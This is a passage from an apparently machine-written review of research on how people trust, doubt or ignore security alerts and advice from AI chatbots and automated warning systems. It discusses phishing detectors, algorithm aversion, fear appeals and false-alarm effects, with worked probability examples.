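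| Screen lock | Turn it off, or wait as long as possible | 1 | 5 |

The chatbot justified running more than one antivirus program by saying that if one missed a piece of malware, another might catch it. This sounded like common sense, since most people already believe that two defences are better than one. To reject the advice, users had to know that two antivirus programs running at the same time can interfere with each other. Most of those who doubted the advice had that kind of prior knowledge, and one had heard bad things about the brands the chatbot recommended.

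People can see the danger of turning off a screen lock without technical knowledge, because they can picture a stranger or a visitor sitting down at an unlocked computer with customers' details on it. Roughly the same is true of encryption, because people could see that company data should be protected even if they did not know how encryption worked. Lit and colleagues conclude that people need only a simple idea of the danger to start questioning advice.

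Some of the doubt about screen locks may have come from the topic rather than the bad advice. Five of the eight people who rated the *sound* chatbot on screen locks distrusted it too. It had also made up recommendations, including delays of 30 minutes or more for convenience, and one participant called such advice "absurd". People were right to be wary of both chatbots on that topic.

People may also respond differently to advice to add protection than to advice to do without it. The antivirus advice told people to add protection, and one person who followed the firewall advice thought the added rules made the computer more secure. The advice on encryption and screen locks told people to do without protection. If people find it easier to believe that they need more security than less, they will be more open to false alerts than to false reassurance. Passwords do not fit this pattern very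 well, since most people followed the advice to choose a short or simple one. The chatbot had told them that long passwords were outdated, and the researchers suggest that people took this for one more set of password rules.

The laptop user's situation is more like the antivirus task than the screen-lock one. An unfamiliar program that connects to the internet could plausibly be spyware, and the recommended action is protective. To recognise the error, the user has to know that printer manufacturers install programs of this kind.

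People also judged the chatbot by whether its directions matched the screen, which was the one thing they could check. When a button was where the chatbot said it would be, their trust tended to rise, even if pressing the button was a bad idea. One person's trust rating rose from two to three out of five while the chatbot was advising them to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find the setting. Another person, who followed firewall directions in the wrong program, lost all trust in the chatbot because the menus did not match. Accurate directions for wiping a laptop may therefore lead people to trust the chatbot's verdict on the program more than they should. Lit and colleagues propose displaying advice separately from step-by-step instructions, so that people judge each on its own.

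Overall, people trusted the chatbot that gave sound advice more than the one that gave harmful advice (34 of 42 ratings versus 11 of 28). The quality of the advice had less effect on what they did. One participant who followed the firewall instructions had "little confidence in their correctness" but did not know how else to do the task. Another complained that the chatbot could not justify its password advice, then made a password from the names of a person and a pet.

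The study is weaker evidence that people obey advice they distrust than it first appears, because the set-up encouraged them to. Participants had no internet access and nothing else to consult. The written instructions told them to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice, they knew that researchers were watching, and the computer was not theirs. Most participants were under 31. There were only about six people per topic, so one or two different choices would change the ranking in the middle of the table. The explanations for why people believed or doubted the chatbot are more useful than the percentages.

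### Whether imperfect advice still helps

People can follow a lot of wrong advice and still do better with an adviser than without one, as Skitka's students did. Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, an online study of 489 people who judged emails with and without guidance. One group received generic tips, a second received accurate advice about features of each email, and a third received similar advice with occasional errors, like those an AI system might make.

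Advice about the particular email worked better than generic tips, but errors in it could reduce people's accuracy. *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), Saka's short account of the work, says that wrong advice "can do more harm than good". This can happen with a single email, because wrong advice may lead someone to abandon a correct judgment. Whether the adviser does more harm than good overall depends on how often its advice is wrong and how much damage each error does.

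Let e be the share of messages on which the adviser is wrong. Let g be the improvement in people's accuracy when it is right, and h the reduction when it is wrong. The adviser improves accuracy overall when (1 − e)g is greater than eh, which rearranges to

e < g / (g + h)

The SmishX results give rough estimates of g and h for phishing messages. When SmishX was right, the share of phishing messages that people identified rose from 83.0% to 97.1%, so g is about 14 points. On the message it got wrong, the share of people who identified it as phishing fell from 48% to about 12%, so h is about 36 points. SmishX would help people catch more phishing as long as it missed fewer than about 28% of phishing messages, and it missed none of the 259 in the researchers' tests. The estimate of h comes from one message that people also found unusually hard, so the true limit could be quite different, but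 SmishX seems to be well within it.

People's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8% after they read SmishX's replies, and participants aged 65 and over improved by about as much. Most of the improvement was on legitimate messages, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.5%. People had wrongly flagged many of these messages before reading the replies, which helped them correct most of those mistakes.

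But participants would have scored 100% by copying every one of SmishX's answers, so the improvement reflects its accuracy more than their judgment. In all 90 cases where participants disagreed with SmishX after reading its explanation, the participants were wrong. In 72 of them, they still treated a legitimate message as phishing, often because they distrusted shortened links or were cautious by habit. Walton College's *Phishing for Billions* describes a similar reluctance to rely on anti-phishing tools in general.

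SmishX also shows how much an adviser can gain by collecting evidence before advising the user. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,200 messages, with and without the information it gathers about links and companies.

| | With the extra evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages detected | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Predictive value if 1% of messages are malicious | 36% | 12% |

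The last row is calculated from their results using the formula for predictive value. The extra evidence barely changed detection, but it cut false alerts by about three-quarters and tripled the share of alerts that would be true. Without it, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the legitimate messages that contained links. Nearly half of the test messages were malicious, and the researchers left out any with dead links, so SmishX may do less well on ordinary phones. Still, reducing false alerts this way looks more promising than expecting users to recognise them.

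People can also question a chatbot instead of just reading its verdict. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*. In the study, 34 people judged three emails alone and three while talking to an AI assistant. Another 24 people, who had a background in computer science, judged two samples of network traffic alone and two with an assistant. With the assistant, the email group mistook fewer legitimate emails for phishing, and the traffic group missed fewer break-ins.

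The researchers' instructions to the assistants may account for some of that difference. They told the traffic assistant to treat every event as potentially malicious unless it was convincingly shown to be harmless. This should lead it to miss fewer break-ins, just as lowering a detector's threshold does. Everyone in the traffic group also worked alone first, so practice may have helped. Each person made only two or three assisted judgments, so the results could not be very precise.

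In the conversations, people accepted suggestions more readily when the assistant sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Overly agreeable assistants had also biased people's decisions in pilot tests, so the researchers told the email assistant not to side too early with whatever the user suspected. An ordinary chatbot may have no such instruction. If the laptop user begins with "I think this is spyware", an agreeable chatbot could repeat that guess as a confident alert.

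### What people stood to lose

Participants in these experiments never had to give up anything they would miss. In the email study, obeying a false alert meant not opening a web page. In the studies of text messages and phishing detectors, a mistake was a wrong answer in a survey. The study by Lit and colleagues came closest to real consequences, but its participants changed settings on a computer they would never use again.

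Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. People might check more carefully if they could lose a day's work and a folder of photographs, as participants in the maze experiments seemed to do when they were paid more. But someone who believes a stranger is reading their messages is also frightened and in a hurry, unlike the participants who labelled text messages.

The staged messages removed information that people normally have. Alice was invented, so participants could not know whether she was expecting a particular email. With their own messages, people know whether they have ordered a parcel or opened an account, which should help them to recognise some false alerts. But this knowledge can also mislead them. Some people rejected SmishX's correct alerts because the message seemed to fit the circumstances, such as a delivery.

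True alerts were also more common than they would be in many real settings. Two of the three possible warnings in the email study were true, as were all of SmishX's alerts. If people sensed this, it made sense for them to obey. If most alerts had been false, people who obeyed them would usually have acted needlessly.

An experiment could come much closer to the laptop user's problem without putting anyone's photographs at risk. Researchers could have people do an hour of paid work, then show them an alert recommending a reset that would delete it. The alert would be true for some people and false for others, and they could tell which by making a simple check, such as looking up a program's publisher. The researchers could record who checked, who reset the machine straight away and who ignored a real threat, then pay everyone in full.

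## Fear and distrust of AI as reasons to ignore its warnings

Some people kept rejecting SmishX's correct answers because they distrusted shortened links or were cautious by habit. At home, the laptop user might ignore an AI's warning for other reasons. They might be too frightened of spyware to face the problem, be afraid of the AI itself, or think that chatbots are often wrong. In each case they leave the program on the laptop, so we cannot tell the reason from their behaviour alone.

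| | What the user thinks | What the user will probably do | What might change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of the threat** | "Someone is reading my messages" | Act quickly if there is something they can do, otherwise avoid the subject | A step they can manage |
| **Fear of the AI** | "I don't know what this thing wants with my computer" | Deny it access, switch it off or ask a person | The same warning from a human |
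| **Doubt about accuracy** | "It gets things wrong" | Ignore the alert or check it | Good evidence, or a good record |

The evidence for these predictions is uneven. Researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns, and have run many experiments on doubts about algorithms. They have done much less research on fear of an AI with access to someone's computer.

### Frightening messages

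Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. According to the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the message is manipulative.

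Suppose an adviser finds real spyware on the laptop. It could write:

> Spyware is recording everything you type. Criminals may already have your bank details and private messages. Your computer is not safe.

Or it could write:

> This program is probably spyware, which can record what you type. Use your phone to change your bank password now. It takes about five minutes, and the old password will stop working.

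The first alert doesn't tell the user what to do. Someone who has no idea how to remove spyware may close the laptop and decide that these warnings are always exaggerated. That would look like distrust of the adviser, even though the user ignored the alert because they believed it and felt unable to act on it. The second alert tells the user what to do, why it should work, and how easy it is, so the model predicts that more people will act.

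The prediction about action has better support than the one about denial. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average (d = 0.29) and worked better when they told people what they could do. (Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The team found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, so the first alert may do less good than the second but no harm.

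Better wording does not make an alert true. If the program were a harmless printer utility and the alert's one clear step were "wipe the laptop now", the same combination of fear and easy instructions could lead the user to erase their photographs. In that case, a user who reacted to the first alert with denial would be right, but only by accident.

### Fear of the AI itself

A person can believe an alert and still be uneasy about the AI that raised it. That unease may depend partly on what kind of mind they think the AI has. Gray and Wegner (2012) found that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan and act. If the same is true of security advisers, a chatbot that writes "I'm worried about your laptop" could disturb people more than a far more powerful scanner that expresses no feelings.

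People don't always suspect machines of bad intentions, though. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants found AI more acceptable for checking that others followed moral rules than for making moral decisions. A common reason was the belief that AI has no ulterior motives and so wouldn't relax the rules out of self-interest. Checking a program for signs of spyware seems closer to checking compliance than to making a moral decision. Users who reason this way may forget that the company behind the adviser has its own motives, such as making its product look useful.

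People may also find an adviser more manipulative when it disagrees with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026; *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The more an adviser seemed to support their initial view, the less manipulative they found it, with correlations of about −.4 for both AI and human advisers. A user who is sure that a program is spyware might therefore be most suspicious of a chatbot when it correctly tells them the program is harmless.

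Studies of "AI anxiety" often measure something other than fear of an AI security adviser. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire, covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, misuse and loss of control, and humanlike robots. Someone could score highly because they fear for their job and still follow every virus warning. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examines whether unrequested help from ChatGPT makes people question their own competence. That could matter for unrequested alerts, but self-doubt is different from fear of what an AI might do with one's files.

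Unease about personal data is closer to the laptop user's situation. *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of consumer research, lists invasion of privacy and errors among the perceptions that may lead people to distrust and resist AI, and describes earlier findings as inconsistent. People may also feel differently about an AI that can act than about one that only gives advice. *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, separates two perspectives on acceptance, AI as a tool and AI as a partly independent agent. The laptop user might paste a program's name into a chatbot but refuse to let an agent search the hard drive.

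That refusal can be reasonable, because an agent that reads the screen may also read private messages and bank statements. But it leaves the adviser with less evidence, so fear of the AI can contribute to the errors that justify doubting it. For example, a chatbot is more likely to mistake a printer utility for spyware if the user won't mention owning a printer.

### How much a little suspicion matters

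The odds formula from the section on explanations can show how suspicion of an AI's motives would affect a careful user. Suppose 5% of unfamiliar programs are spyware, and the adviser flags 95% of spyware and 5% of harmless programs. An alert then raises the probability that a program is spyware from 5% to 50%.

Now suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI would call the program spyware whatever the truth, perhaps because it wants more control over the laptop. From the user's point of view, the chance of an alert is now:

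- 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.95) = 96% if the program is spyware
- 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.05) = 24% if it is harmless

The alert is therefore only four times as likely when a program is spyware as when it is harmless, compared with 19 times before. For this user, it raises the probability of spyware to only about 17%. At the earlier prices, that is too low to justify wiping the laptop, which requires 40%, but far above the 1% needed to justify changing a password. So even someone who is rather afraid of the AI has good reason to take the cheaper steps it recommends, provided that they don't give the AI more access.

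Someone who thought the adviser had a false-alert rate of 24% would reach almost the same answer. But a convincing reason from the AI might reassure that person, whereas someone who suspected the AI's motives could dismiss the reason as part of the deception and would need evidence from another source.

No published experiment seems to have measured people's fear of AI and then recorded whether they followed its security alerts.

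### What opinion polls can tell us

Public worry about AI is widespread. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American adults for the research site Our World in Data and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

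The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. But these people may fear criminals who use AI rather than the AI that warns them about an attack. That fear might make them pay *more* attention to a security alert, including one from an AI.

These figures don't show that people ignore AI advisers. In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's international research, which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Widespread fear has evidently not prevented widespread use, although this research compares countries, so the fearful people and the daily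 users may be different people.

Favourable opinions of AI don't reliably predict behaviour either. In the lottery experiment, people rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92). They then gave an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the AI and human advisers suggested an amount, both suggested about £36, so people who trusted the AI more had little reason to give a different sum.

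### Algorithm aversion

Many people ignore an AI because they expect it to be wrong, not because they fear it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known research on this, reports five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster.

In the first study, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer and used real application data to predict the class percentile that past students had achieved. One group made 15 practice forecasts and then saw the correct answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the answers, a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's along with the answers, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for ten more students. They earned $1 for each chosen forecast that fell within five percentiles of the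 truth.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was also lower.

| Average confidence | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| In themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own, usually larger, mistakes did not clearly lower their confidence in themselves. Their preference for their own forecasts cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

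The effect appeared again when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. In the airline task, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Most people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, yet they still avoided it more than people who had never seen it perform. The exception was the smaller airline experiment, where this difference could have been due to chance when the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better.

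Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. A bonus of $1.78 means the model came within five percentiles of the right answer for fewer than two students in ten, which may have surprised people who had read that "thoughtful analysts" built it. The mistake was choosing an even worse forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

The laptop user seems likely to be less averse than these participants, because few home users think they are good at recognising spyware. The participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. They were less willing to bet on it when a more generous payment rule made the task feel easier, because they became more confident in their own forecasts.

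### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, read some advice and could then change their answer. In each task, everyone received advice of the same quality, but some people read that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

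weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, someone might guess that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, read advice that he weighs 163, and change the guess to 152. The guess has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 45%.

| Task | Participants | Advice "from people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
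| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict whether someone would like a date | 286 | 26% | 38% |

The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice. In another experiment, participants could choose their adviser, and 39 of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant.

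In the weight-guessing task, people read that the algorithm had based its calculations on earlier participants' estimates, so the task barely tested fear of a non-human mind. People also relied on the algorithm less than they should have, moving less than halfway towards its advice even though that advice was within a pound of the right answer.

People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among experienced professional forecasters, who relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result. A security professional may therefore be more likely than an ordinary laptop user to reject a good AI adviser.

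### Reconciling the two findings

The two sets of experiments conflict less than you would expect from their names. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than they chose a human. Dietvorst's main finding is about people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes, as users of a security adviser do when they discover false alerts.

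Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* mentions another possible explanation, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This does not fit the weight-guessing task very well, since participants were trying to win a prize for themselves.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) offers a broader explanation, based on 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans (d = 0.27) when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). For example, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. People also expressed a stronger preference for AI than they showed in their behavior.

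By this account, people should be more willing to believe an AI about a suspicious link, which seems to call for technical knowledge, than about whether a partner is spying on them. The laptop user might trust the AI or distrust it, because spotting spyware seems like a task for a machine, but the right answer depends on which printer that person owns.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a slight overall aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often a product of how researchers study it. The average includes experiments from before modern chatbots existed, so it is a poor guide to how someone will treat a chatbot's warning in 2026.

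### Distrust of phishing tools

In one experiment, 465 people judged emails with help from an aid that looked like a person, an aid that looked like an AI, a plain-text aid, or no aid at all. Some versions explained their decisions, and some told people afterwards whether they had been right. The aids helped whether they looked human or artificial, and participants' comments were generally positive. Explanations helped when the aid looked human but not when it looked like an AI.

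If people suspected the AI's motives, its reasons would probably do little good. But people who were afraid of the AI would probably not have found it as helpful as the human aid. Perhaps participants instead expected a person to give reasons and took a machine's verdict as the output of a calculation, though we cannot tell from the experiment.

Feedback raised trust in every kind of aid, which seems to contradict Dietvorst's finding that seeing an algorithm's results lowers confidence in it. The tasks may explain the difference. An email is either phishing or legitimate, so feedback on a good aid mostly shows that it was right, while a forecast of a student's percentile is nearly always off by some amount.

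Schuetz, Steelman and Syler (2022) asked whether people would rely fully on an anti-phishing tool if it were accurate enough. In two studies, greater accuracy increased trust, but people relied on the tool too little even when it was 100% accurate. The researchers treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. They attributed the distrust to the number of predictions the tool made and to people not knowing how it worked.

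The Walton College article on reluctance to use anti-phishing tools, which covers the same research, reports that 97% of users relied only partly on programs described as 100% accurate. This figure may be less dramatic than it sounds, because partial reliance could mean overruling the tool once or on half the emails. For comparison, people who had read SmishX's correct answers still disagreed with about 7% of them. Users also have good reason to doubt a claim that a security product is never wrong, since no real product is perfect.

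According to the article, people also want to know what information about them a tool uses. Some of the distrust may therefore have been unease about privacy, which greater accuracy would not remove. This could help explain why Schuetz and colleagues found that better performance raised trust without removing distrust. It also suggests that "transparency" can mean giving reasons for individual verdicts, which the 465-person experiment tested, or explaining how a tool works and what it does with people's email, which those who distrust it may want to know.

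Some people ignore AI advice for reasons that have little to do with the AI. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people disregarded AI recommendations because of how others might see them, even when other people's opinions didn't affect their pay. They did worse at the task as a result. An employee might ignore a correct phishing warning so that colleagues don't think they depend on a machine. The laptop user, alone at home, has less reason to worry about that.

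### When fear of AI might make people obey

People who fear AI often do so because they think it is extremely capable, and that belief is also a reason to obey its warnings. If the laptop user thinks the AI knows more about computers than any person, they may feel foolish for questioning it and defer to it as they would to other authorities. Studies have found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable, which is consistent with this, although the studies compared AI with humans and did not measure fear.

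Suppose a user believes the adviser flags 99.9% of spyware and only 0.1% of harmless programs. If 5% of unfamiliar programs are spyware, this user would think an alert had about a 98% chance of being correct, but the true figure for the adviser described earlier is 50%. They would probably wipe the laptop without looking for the printer manufacturer's name.

If the same user is also slightly suspicious of the AI's motives, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would call the program spyware whether or not it was, the user's probability that it is spyware falls from 98% to about 21%. Believing that the AI is more capable would hardly raise that figure, because the user would still think a harmless program had at least a 20% chance of setting off an alert.

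Fear of AI could lead people either to follow its warnings or to ignore them, depending on whether they are more impressed by its abilities or more worried about its intentions. A poll question about whether AI threatens humanity does not separate these two attitudes. Someone who answers "very concerned" might wipe their laptop as soon as a chatbot recommends it, or might refuse to tell the chatbot anything.

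## How repeated false alerts change what users do

Someone whose antivirus program has already raised five false alerts this year will probably take the sixth alert less seriously, and may also wonder what threats the program is missing. But if the user never found out that the five alerts were false, they could make the user trust the program more.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance on silence (Meyer's term is "reliance") means taking no precautions while it raises none.

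In principle, false alerts should make users less likely to comply with alerts, while missed threats should make them less likely to assume they are safe when there is no alert. If an antivirus program flags five harmless programs as spyware, the user has reason to doubt its next alert but no obvious reason to look for spyware it missed. If it misses real spyware, the user should check the laptop more often but still take the program's alerts seriously.

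Some overlap would be reasonable, because a program that makes one kind of mistake may be badly made and so prone to the other. To find out whether people distinguish between the two kinds, an experimenter has to tell them which to expect.

### When false alerts damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that required some mental arithmetic, and pressed a key when the reading left its safe range. The gauge failed in half of the 80 test periods, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that announced failures. The researchers told the students with imperfect aids which kind of error to expect.

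| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid that missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| True alerts followed | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alerts followed | does not apply | 35% | does not apply |

Missed failures had no measurable effect on compliance. Students whose aid missed four out of five failures still responded immediately to its alerts, which was appropriate because those alerts were always true. False alerts slowed people down a great deal. Students whose aid gave false alerts took longer to respond to its true alerts than students without an aid took to notice the same failures, which was 0.91 seconds.

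These students seem to have checked the gauge after each alert instead of ignoring the aid. They followed 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones, much better than the 94% and 65% in Skitka's experiment with 80 students. But overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students who had no aid.

The false alerts also made students rely less on the aid's silence. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alert came. They evidently kept checking it, because their joystick errors before any alert or failure averaged 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none. Students whose aid missed failures averaged 182, and the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance.

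Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alerts more than missed failures, and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. The interruptions may also have distracted them. In an earlier simulation, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alerts drew their gaze towards the instruments the alerts concerned and away from their other work (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

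The experiment had about eight students in each group, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. It also compared aids that a designer could rarely choose between, since lowering a real detector's threshold adds false alerts but reduces missed threats. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), tested that trade-off on student pilots watching for other aircraft. At the lower threshold, false alerts rose from 10 to 16 and missed conflicts fell from 10 to 4. The pilots complied less with alerts, but their accuracy and their performance on the other task improved. But Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, had reported worse performance on other tasks when a similar display gave more false alerts. There is therefore stronger evidence that false alerts make users comply less with alerts than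 that they make users rely less on the aid when it is silent.

If an antivirus program keeps flagging harmless files, a laptop user might stop trusting that no alert means no threat, and start running extra scans every week. Those scans would be wasted effort if the program rarely missed anything.

### Crying wolf

Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people comply less with alerts after receiving false ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how residents of Carnation, Washington, stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms.

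Tornado warnings provide the largest body of evidence, since about 75% of those issued in the United States are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning in their area for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). People in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to have sheltered or taken other precautions. According to their summary of earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, a high share of false warnings in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%.

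*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a survey of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, which found no link between a county's share of false tornado warnings and whether people had taken precautions. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true average was about 87%. Those who thought false warnings were more common were slightly more likely to have taken precautions.

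The two results may be compatible. About 30% of the people in the second study lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and few lived anywhere with accurate warnings, so there was little variation to reveal an effect. Trainor's team also urged caution about its own result. Its respondents couldn't have been reacting to the official figures, because forecasters don't tell the public when a warning was false. In addition, 65% of respondents thought that false alarms almost never happened in their area. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to estimate the false alarm rate, or perhaps counties with many false warnings differ in some other way.

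Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect their response to later warnings. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 44% agreed that they would be more critical. Respondents were predicting what they would do, and people's stated attitudes to automation have predicted their behaviour poorly.

Continuing to shelter is sensible even when three warnings in four are false. Going down to a basement takes a few minutes and a tornado can kill, so a 25% chance is more than enough reason to go. Wiping a device every time an adviser recommends it would demand much more of the user, so we should not expect people to tolerate false alarms from such demanding security alerts as they do false tornado warnings.

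### False alerts that people can understand

Two systems with equally poor records can affect trust very differently. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator and gave some of them a collision alarm that was right five times out of 17. For half of these drivers, the 12 false alarms sounded at random. For the rest, they sounded during a visible event that turned out not to matter, such as a parked car straightening up.

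Afterwards, drivers who had heard random false alarms rated their trust in the system at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for those who had heard understandable false alarms and 3.3 for those whose alarm had always been right. When a real danger developed, drivers who had heard understandable false alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard random ones slowed down less and swerved more. In the one emergency that developed too fast for drivers to see it coming, the type of alarm made no clear difference.

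People make a similar distinction about tornadoes. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, the largest group described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed. Another 35% described a warning with no good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) accordingly advises agencies to be open with the public, because this can reduce scepticism.

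Air traffic controllers are also tolerant of false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009) examined 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded because they could see the aircraft on radar, whereas home users have no comparable way to see spyware for themselves.

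A written explanation can make a false alert understandable. If the chatbot flags the printer utility because it starts with the computer and connects to the internet, the user may later see this as a reasonable mistake and trust the next alert just as much. That is useful if the adviser is usually right. But the drivers trusted their alarm at least as much as a perfect one, even though it was wrong 71% of the time, so understandable mistakes can also lead users to keep trusting an unreliable adviser.

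### Distrust and habituation

People can stop responding to a warning they still trust. Through habituation, they pay less attention to an alert the more often they see it, and this can happen even if every alert is true. An office worker who sees the same yellow banner on every external email may believe the banner and still not notice it on a malicious one.

If users ignore alerts because they have learned to distrust the adviser, it needs to become more accurate, and they need to see that it has. If they have merely stopped noticing the alerts, redesigning them or pausing them for a few days may be enough.

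In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues measured habituation with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day workweek. Attention to repeated security warnings fell, then partly recovered overnight. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The team then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. Changing a warning's appearance gives people no new information about its accuracy, so distrust alone cannot explain the difference.

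Forcing people to interact with a warning can also help. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* cites experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which warnings that required some action kept working despite repetition. But a more prominent warning can draw attention to the wrong thing. In interviews with 18 people for the same paper, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn found that the timing of a warning could make people suspect the app that displayed it of invading their privacy.

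### What browser makers learned

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. These rates were encouraging, because many experts had assumed that nearly everyone ignored such warnings.

Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that a connection is secure, were less effective. Users continued past a third of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. These warnings are often false, so users may have continued partly because they had learned to distrust them, but that cannot explain the gap between the browsers. Their designs differed, and Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site so that the same warning did not appear again.

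Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues reported that nearly 30% more of all users chose the safe option, which they attributed to the new design making that option more prominent. They also reported that they had failed to make the warning easier to understand, which had been another goal. A design that gets people to comply without understanding will presumably get them to obey false alerts too.

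Another approach was to remove the false alerts. Acer and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, studied over 300 million certificate errors in Chrome. They found that harmless causes set off hundreds of millions of warnings a month, and that more than half of the errors came from a problem on the user's own device or network, such as a wrong clock. Google made the warnings more accurate and easier to act on by giving some of these problems their own messages, so that someone with a wrong clock could correct it instead of wondering about an attack.

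### Answering one alert in six

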